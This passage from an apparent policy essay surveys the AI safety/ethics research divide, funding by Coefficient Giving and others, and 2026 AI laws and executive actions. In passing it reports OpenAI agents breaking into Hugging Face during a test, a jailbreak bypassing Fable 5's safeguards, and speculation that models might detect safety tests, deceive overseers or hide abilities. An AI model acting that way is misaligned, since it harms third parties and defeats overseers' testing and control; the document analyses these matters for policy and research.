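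The 83.1 per cent figure probably overstates the separation. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had matched terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were within their own group. These percentages fit the overall figure only if every collaboration counted was between two safety researchers, two ethics researchers or one of each. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out authors who work on both subjects or assigned each of them to one side.

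They also consider the links between the groups fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the fragility therefore comes from the network's dependence on a few prolific authors rather than from the divide. The share of safety-ethics pairs connected by a chain of up to five co-authorships is a better sign of separation. It was 16.9 per cent, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected with random labels.

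Researchers mostly write with colleagues who share their subject. Applying the same method to two neighbouring fields with no history of hostility, such as computer vision and machine translation, would help show whether this divide is unusual. The study also can't show that talk of extinction caused the divide. Safety research grew partly out of philosophers' work on superintelligence, while ethics research drew on social science and studies of discrimination, so the two might have stayed apart even if nobody had argued about extinction.

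### One method for both purposes, and one conflict

Some technical work is useful to both AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Interpretability research, for example, studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, a researcher could use interpretability methods to check whether the model has inferred applicants' ethnicity from their postcodes and is using it against them. Someone worried about scheming could use the same methods to check whether a model recognises safety tests and behaves differently in them. Roytburg and Miller recommend using interpretability tools from safety research for the kind of audits that ethics researchers ask for.

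Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, agree that some work has several uses, and mention filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models. But they argue that researchers use "alignment" for three different aims, which sometimes conflict:

- *Task reliability*: the system does what its developers and users want.
- *Social judiciousness*: the system doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society.
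- *Takeover avoidance*: the system doesn't pursue goals that would lead it to take control from people.

Their clearest example of a conflict is hallucination, when a language model states something false as if it were true. Researchers concerned with present harms have good reason to reduce hallucination, because doing so would reduce misinformation. But a model that makes fewer mistakes is also more competent. Someone who fears a takeover might worry that a model with a more accurate picture of its own situation would be better at deceiving its overseers or hiding its abilities during a test.

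Jha and colleagues do not measure the size of this effect, but suggest it as a subject for future experiments. It may make little difference to the models people use, because companies have a commercial reason to reduce hallucination whatever safety researchers do. But it does affect how researchers should spend their time, since someone worried about a takeover could reasonably leave hallucination to companies and work on a problem that companies are more likely to neglect.

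Both groups want evaluations, but these can also involve a choice between their concerns. An outside auditor with two weeks to examine a model might spend them testing whether it can copy itself to another computer, or whether it treats job applicants of different ethnic groups equally. A model that passed one test could still fail the other. Jha and colleagues warn that an auditor told only to check "alignment" may test for the wrong problem.

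Roytburg and Miller want conferences to hold joint sessions and use mixed panels of reviewers, while Jha and colleagues want separate reviewers for each kind of alignment and think plans to unify the fields are premature. Jha and colleagues support their position with Roytburg and Miller's findings, but they describe the study as one of citations when it counted co-authors. Researchers can cite each other's work often without writing a paper together, so the study doesn't show that the two groups ignore each other. Separate reviewers make sense for a paper about AI takeover or a paper about bias, but a mixed panel seems better for a new interpretability method that could help with both.

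### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

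Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the increase. Rapid progress, coding agents and the revenue of AI companies have led the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants to think that AI could now transform the world within a few years. There would be less reason to hurry if that were wrong, but the post says most of the work would be worth doing anyway. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors, and wants charities to be large enough to use their money well when it arrives.

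Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman.

Some of the grants pay for the evidence that others use to judge the risk. Epoch AI, which produces the capability index that Cunningham and colleagues used, is getting $68 million over three years. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is getting more than $70 million over two years. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and outsiders can check the data they publish. But a funder that worries about loss of control will tend to pay for measurements of that danger, so there will be more evidence about it than about problems whose funders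 have less money.

Governments and companies also pay for this research. The British government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. OpenAI announced $10 million in grants the same year for research on controlling superhuman systems. Most company spending is harder to see because it pays for the companies' own staff. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Anthropic has separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers.

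Work on present harms has wealthy supporters too. In 2025 ten American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, formed a coalition called Humanity AI to support work on AI's effects on democracy, education, jobs and culture. In Europe, European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* describes grants to groups working on subjects such as migration, health care and consumer rights. The published amounts differ widely:

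| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | AI safety, security and field-building |
| British government | £100 million | Initial funding, 2023 | The taskforce that became the AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI | $10 million | Announced 2023 | Outside research on controlling superhuman AI |
| Anthropic | $200 million | Committed by October 2026 | Effects on workers |
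| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years, announced 2025 | AI's effects on society |
| European AI & Society Fund | €2.4 million | 2025 | Public-interest groups in Europe |

Humanity AI will spend $100 million a year if it spreads its money evenly, which is less than Coefficient Giving gave Resolution in a single grant. The European fund received a record 325 proposals in 2025. Its €2.4 million, split equally among them, would have come to about €7,400 each.

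These figures don't show how much the world spends on each problem. They leave out most company spending and many studies of bias and privacy that universities and government research agencies pay for, which no AI funder's report would include. The comparison is fairer for campaign groups and independent institutes, which depend more on donations. Among these organizations, those worried about advanced AI appear to have much richer supporters.

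### Pandemics and nuclear war

Coefficient Giving's grants for biosecurity have grown about as fast as its grants for AI safety. The biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million in the first part of 2026. In both 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving gave between five and six times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity.

Risk estimates alone would not justify any particular funding ratio. In the figures from Ord and the superforecasters, the risk from AI ranges from slightly higher than the risk from pandemics to about thirty times as high, and a funder would also have to consider how easily each risk can be reduced.

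Nuclear security lost a major donor when the MacArthur Foundation decided in 2021 to wind down its grants in the field. An evaluation had cast doubt on whether the foundation could reach its main goal, and the foundation did not give AI as a reason for leaving. It made the decision more than a year before ChatGPT and about four years before Humanity AI, which it now helps to lead. Without those dates, its list of grants might suggest that AI had displaced nuclear security.

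### Donations after Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. One per cent of that would be about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

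Anthropic has also promised 5 per cent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. It matches shares that employees donate, and can give three for each one donated by long-serving employees. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives TechCrunch's estimates of about $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching shares.

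Very little of this money has reached anyone yet. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the amounts depend on the share price, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The new gifts reported since the listing are much smaller and are unrelated to AI safety. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, and the US Treasury secretary said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to a savings programme for children.

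TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety and to groups associated with effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival laboratories combined. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) The registrations are a sign of unusual interest, but Anthropic had 5,300 employees by November, so they are weak evidence of what the rest will support. Peter Singer, whose philosophy influenced many of these donors, hopes the money will reduce extreme poverty, and animal charities are preparing for donations.

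If much of the money does go to AI safety, the field will depend on the success of the companies it studies. A research institute that expects a large gift of Anthropic shares would lose money if the share price fell, and a successful campaign to halt the development of superintelligence would probably make the price fall sharply. Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Campaigners for a halt, such as MIRI, may therefore find it harder to get this money than researchers who try to make the companies' models safer. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares early and giving charities cash with no conditions.

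### Has AI safety grown at the expense of other work?

Some organisations have openly moved resources to AI. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI might arrive by 2030 and that too few people were working on the risks. It kept its older advice on other problems online but planned to do less new work on them. This is a clear case of displacement within one organisation, because staff time spent on AI can't also go to problems such as global poverty.

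Coefficient Giving is a different case, because its whole budget has grown. Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews* put its total for 2025 at over $1 billion, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes this as a rise of more than 50 per cent. Taking exactly $1 billion and 50 per cent gives a rough breakdown:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | +109% |
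| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | +117% |
| Everything else | about $470 million | about $580 million | about +25% |
| Total | about $670 million | $1 billion | +50% |

On these figures, AI safety rose from about 25 to 35 per cent of the total, and funding for everything else also grew. The true increase for everything else could be larger, since both totals were minimums. But the last category may include some AI policy work, and Coefficient Giving may not count commitments the same way in every report.

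Global health funding has also grown. GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving had increased its support and set aside $175 million for 2026, and in July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to $1 billion. These causes have not lost funding, though they might have received even more without the growth in AI safety. But Coefficient Giving reports that it has more promising projects than its staff can assess, which suggests that money is not its main constraint.

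Critics such as O'Sullivan worry about what happens to work on AI's present harms, and none of this evidence shows that. To show displacement, a study would have to find that this work received less money than it would have without the concern about extinction. Researchers could compare foundations that made AI safety a priority with similar ones that did not, and track how much each gave to work on surveillance, bias and labour conditions before and after that change. If those grants grew more slowly at the foundations that prioritised AI safety, displacement would be a likely explanation. Researchers could also ask groups that lost a grant where the money went.

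No published study appears to have measured whether the framing has drawn money or research away from AI ethics. Hoes and Gilardi tested what people worry about, not where money goes. Roytburg and Miller's sample contains almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, so it shows no sign that safety research has pushed ethics research out of the main conferences. But the counts depend partly on the lists of terms they used, and ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety research.

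The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX could provide another test. Ahmed and colleagues describe how its Future Fund put a great deal of money into AI safety and related causes in 2022, then dissolved when FTX went bankrupt later that year. If the fund had been drawing researchers away from work on present harms, some should have returned to it when the grants stopped. A study could track what the people who lost grants worked on next.

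Displacement may be more likely among researchers than in budgets. A foundation can raise more money, but training a good machine-learning researcher takes years. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for the best people, and a small group studying bias in welfare software may not be able to match those salaries. Roytburg and Miller could test whether this is happening, because their data show which papers each author published and when. They could count how many people moved from ethics to safety after 2022 and how many moved the other way, and check whether newcomers replaced those who left.

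## What has the framing changed in law and government policy?

A foundation that treats AI as a catastrophic risk can move its money, but a government also has to decide whose freedom to restrict. Most governments combine nonproliferation, which limits who may build, hold or release powerful AI, with resilience, which strengthens society's defences and its ability to recover, whoever holds the technology. People who fear a few extremely powerful systems tend to put nonproliferation first, while people who see AI as another general-purpose technology tend to prefer resilience.

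### Two responses to AI-assisted cyberattack

Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in hospital software much faster than any human expert. A government could keep the model away from attackers, or help hospitals fix the flaws before attackers find them.

| | Nonproliferation | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| What the government does | Licenses models, limits who may use them, controls exports of chips | Pays for testing and repairs in hospitals, schools and power grids, and rewards people who report flaws |
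| Who bears the burden | AI companies and their law-abiding customers | Taxpayers and the operators of vulnerable systems |
| How it could fail | Attackers get an equally good model elsewhere | Repairs come too late or never reach the weakest organisations |

The value of nonproliferation depends partly on resilience. Suppose a restriction keeps the model from attackers for six months, until a freely downloadable one matches it. If hospitals fix half of their remaining flaws every two months, an eighth are left by then. If hospitals need a year to fix half, about 71 per cent are left, and the delay has achieved much less.

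### Eighteen days of nonproliferation

The US government tried nonproliferation on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models it had launched days earlier, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality.

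According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Commerce Department withdrew the export controls on 30 June (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

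The order cut off many people who posed no threat, including some who could have used the models to find flaws in their own systems. Without the evidence behind the order, outsiders can't tell whether it prevented an attack. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

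Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a voluntary approach. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or permits for AI models. Companies could give the government access to their most capable models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) puts the early access period at up to 30 days. The executive order also supported resilience by telling agencies to strengthen the government's own systems against attacks that use AI.

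In practice, the voluntary system may have become closer to licensing. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration gave approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Officials finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that nobody outside it knows which models it covers.

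### The case against extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued against this kind of policy a month before the export order, in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's slow effect on jobs but thinks its dangers are abnormal. He argues that AI develops abilities even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell.

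Narayanan and Kapoor think an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more of these features it has:

- It acts on anticipated harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

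As far as the public record shows, the June export order had all three. California's AI safety law has the first but little of the other two, since a legislature passed it and it mostly requires companies to disclose what they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objection is that nonproliferation would be very hard to maintain. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though they need enriched uranium, which is difficult to make. The main techniques for building AI are well known, and Narayanan and Kapoor think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, a government would have to restrict openly released models, then paid access to capable ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. It would then face the same demands when the next powerful technology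 arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite earlier attempts to restrict digital technology. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Programs that find software flaws far faster than people have been freely available for years, and defenders use them heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again.

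This is a strong case against relying on restrictions to stop misuse, but it is weaker when the danger comes from the company's own system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, so a rule about how OpenAI runs its tests would restrict the organisation responsible. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a poor policy if the first serious failure could be irreversible, although Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted.

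They concede that resilience has a weakness too, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is not good at providing them. A president can restrict a company with one order but cannot secure thousands of hospitals that way.

### The case for acting early

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, try to avoid both heavy regulation and waiting. They propose that governments prepare to regulate, by hiring experts, gathering information and creating legal powers they can use later if the danger becomes clear. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

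1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible rules.
3. Nobody yet knows how it will develop or how best to govern it.
4. It will eventually need some governance because of its military and security uses.
5. Governments need a long time to build the capacity to govern it well.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth. If a government needs three years to train inspectors and write rules, but the evidence becomes clear only a year before a crisis, the government will be two years late. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, testing before release, better security for models, and legal definitions that regulators can update quickly. They expect these steps to cost taxpayers money but to place only negligible burdens on companies.

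That last claim is plausible for hiring experts and protecting whistleblowers, but less so for compulsory testing, which could delay a product. They also write that almost anything that slightly improves the odds would be worth doing, given the stakes. As with Bostrom's argument from expected value, large stakes alone aren't evidence that a particular measure works. Legal powers created for an emergency can also be misused, as the unpublished testing framework suggests.

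Amodei made a similar case for starting with information in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He recommended transparency laws that spare smaller developers, followed by narrower and stricter rules if those laws reveal specific dangers. By September he wanted more, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The evaluators would mainly produce evidence, while coordination would restrict development before the evidence was complete. Amodei has a commercial as well as a safety reason to want coordination, because his company would probably find it easier to slow down if its rivals had to as well.

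### What the new laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, is the clearest example of the catastrophe framing in American law. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The law deals only with rare and severe events, although 50 deaths is far below the millions that people usually mean by a global catastrophe.

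Scott Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way out of a dilemma, because premature rules may be useless and late ones may leave people unprotected. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government checks their claims. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (Senate Bill 315). The European Union's rules for general-purpose models are broader:

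| Law | Which models or companies | Main duties | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Similar, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | Within 72 hours |
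| EU, models with "systemic risk" | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the company's revenue | Test the model, reduce its risks and keep it secure | Without undue delay |

The EU threshold is a tenth of California's. The EU's definition of systemic risk also includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so it can cover harms well short of catastrophe. Separate duties apply to nearly all general-purpose models, whether or not they pose a systemic risk. For example, developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. These duties address current complaints and would do little to stop an AI takeover.

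Far more American AI laws deal with present harms than with catastrophic risk. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. More than half the states ban deceptive AI-made campaign material or require a disclaimer, and nearly all prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent. A federal law requires platforms to remove such images when notified. Illinois restricts discriminatory AI in hiring, and Massachusetts limits how police use facial recognition.

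These numbers are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction has stopped lawmakers from dealing with present harms. They don't rule out some displacement, because a count gives a minor disclosure rule the same weight as a major law. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the most ambitious of its kind, ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction. The legislature delayed it, and the US Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The federal government wanted few restrictions on AI companies, and it also opposed strict rules about catastrophic risk.

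### Limits on openly released models

Once a company lets people download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it can't recall every copy or stop users from removing the safeguards. People who fear misuse therefore have a reason to restrict open models. Many researchers and small companies depend on open models because they can study and modify them without asking the developer.

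None of the laws in the table bans open release. The EU excuses many open models from some documentation duties, but not those that pose a systemic risk. A ban is a more realistic fear under proposed laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a government licence before an advanced model could be released, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An official would probably be more cautious about approving an open model, whose release is irreversible, than one the company could switch off.

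A ban in one country would also leave foreign models available. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that public models trail the best ones by only months, an American ban would mainly restrict law-abiding American developers, while attackers could download a foreign model. The ban might still gain time if other governments adopted the same rule.

### Do the rules favour large companies?

Licences and audits can protect established companies because much of the cost is fixed. A $5 million audit would take 0.5 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $1 billion, but only 0.01 per cent if it were $50 billion. Legislators have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller developers, as in California. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would go further and cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in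 the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Because of these thresholds, the laws are unlikely to keep start-ups out of the market. They could still discourage a company just below a threshold from growing past it, but nobody seems to have measured this, and the laws are too new for a good study.

Restricted access is a clearer cause for concern. Before the government became involved, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use their most powerful cybersecurity models, and they often included major business customers. Big companies with good security teams can use such access immediately, while a small hospital may not know whom to ask for it. A policy meant to keep a tool from criminals could therefore widen the gap between well-defended and poorly defended organisations. Resilience funding could narrow that gap if it paid experts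 to use the restricted models on behalf of schools and hospitals.

### The race with China

Describing AI as decisive can encourage governments to race for it. If politicians believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, they may see any delay as dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for the US government to take over advanced AI development in an "AGI Manhattan Project". The wish to stay ahead has already weakened American safety policy. On 21 May 2026 Trump dropped an earlier draft of his AI executive order hours before he was due to sign it. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports that he said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm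 BGR, calls the June version "scaled-back".

That is good evidence that competition is an obstacle to regulation, but not that warnings of catastrophe caused the race. Trump was defending an economic and strategic lead, and countries compete over many technologies that nobody expects to end the world. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone also has a reason to avoid a race, since the winner would be no safer than the loser. The belief most likely to encourage racing is that AI will bring decisive power and that one's own side can control it.

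American policy on chips has not followed a simple arms-race logic either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. US officials suspected the former executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Members of both parties in Congress then pushed for stricter controls, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium, but Megaspeed had already been accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. Until the Commerce Department issued a new rule in November, Chinese developers could also rent computing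 power on such chips through data centres abroad.

### The politics of late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Some of the main commitments had no dates until 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

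The US government has little capacity to check the results itself. Its AI testing centre in the Commerce Department gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Congress may now want more AI regulation. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in one exit poll 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been worried about electricity bills rather than extinction. But 64 per cent of Americans said in a September poll that AI was developing too fast, according to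 AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A new campaign group, Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier AI development and models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

Three bills would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require licences, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the third, the draft SAFE AI Act, the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and it would let regulators limit how fast a company's models improved. The draft has a Republican sponsor, but most of its measures would take effect only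 after 18 months. If Anthropic keeps up its recent pace, its models will improve as much in that time as they once did in three years.

Trump could veto any of these bills. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Democrats hold about 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need around 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A strict federal law is therefore unlikely soon unless Trump changes his mind or another serious incident changes the minds of many Republicans.

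### Using AI in research and handing it control

Dean Ball, a policy writer who recently joined OpenAI, worries that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead to bans on useful research. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Ball thinks weak recursion is normal and strong recursion has never happened.

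Ball accepts METR's report on Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually did the specifying. He would let companies use AI heavily in AI research, partly because they also need it to monitor other AI systems and improve security. He would not let them hand over control, and he supports laws around the world to keep people in charge "in actual fact" as well as in name. Ball's new employer would benefit from this distinction, but it is still useful because it separates a common research practice from the loss of control that people fear.

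The distinction between AI assisting research and AI running it will be hard to write into law. A laboratory could let AI choose experiments one month, judge the results the next and approve the following training run the month after. Each step might look like better assistance. A regulator would need to know whether people sometimes reject the AI's proposals, whether they have good reasons when they do, and whether they could run the project without the AI. The SAFE AI Act would let regulators require "meaningful human oversight", which Ball would probably support. It would also let them limit the growth of capabilities, which could restrict weak recursion as well.

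### Rules that both sides accept

People who disagree about superintelligence still support several of the same rules. Ball wants outside evaluators embedded in the largest AI companies, public reports of worrying incidents, good security, and audits of whether companies follow their own safety practices. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground between the two camps. Winter and Bullock also want some form of disclosure or outside testing, as do Amodei and the sponsors of the new bills.

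People who disagree about the likelihood of catastrophe disagree more about what should follow a bad evaluation result. An evaluator might inform only the company, tell the public, or have the power to stop a release. Someone who considers catastrophe unlikely could accept the evaluator informing the company or the public but oppose letting it stop a release, while someone who expects catastrophe within a few years would find publication alone far too weak. Outside evaluation can begin before they settle this, and its results may help them agree.

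Incident reporting has support for similar reasons, but the laws are poorly designed to catch early warnings. California's duty to report a loss of control applies only if it causes death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack, but their bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Ball would require companies to disclose such incidents even if they did no material harm. A law could do that by requiring companies to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, whether it began in a test or in a product.
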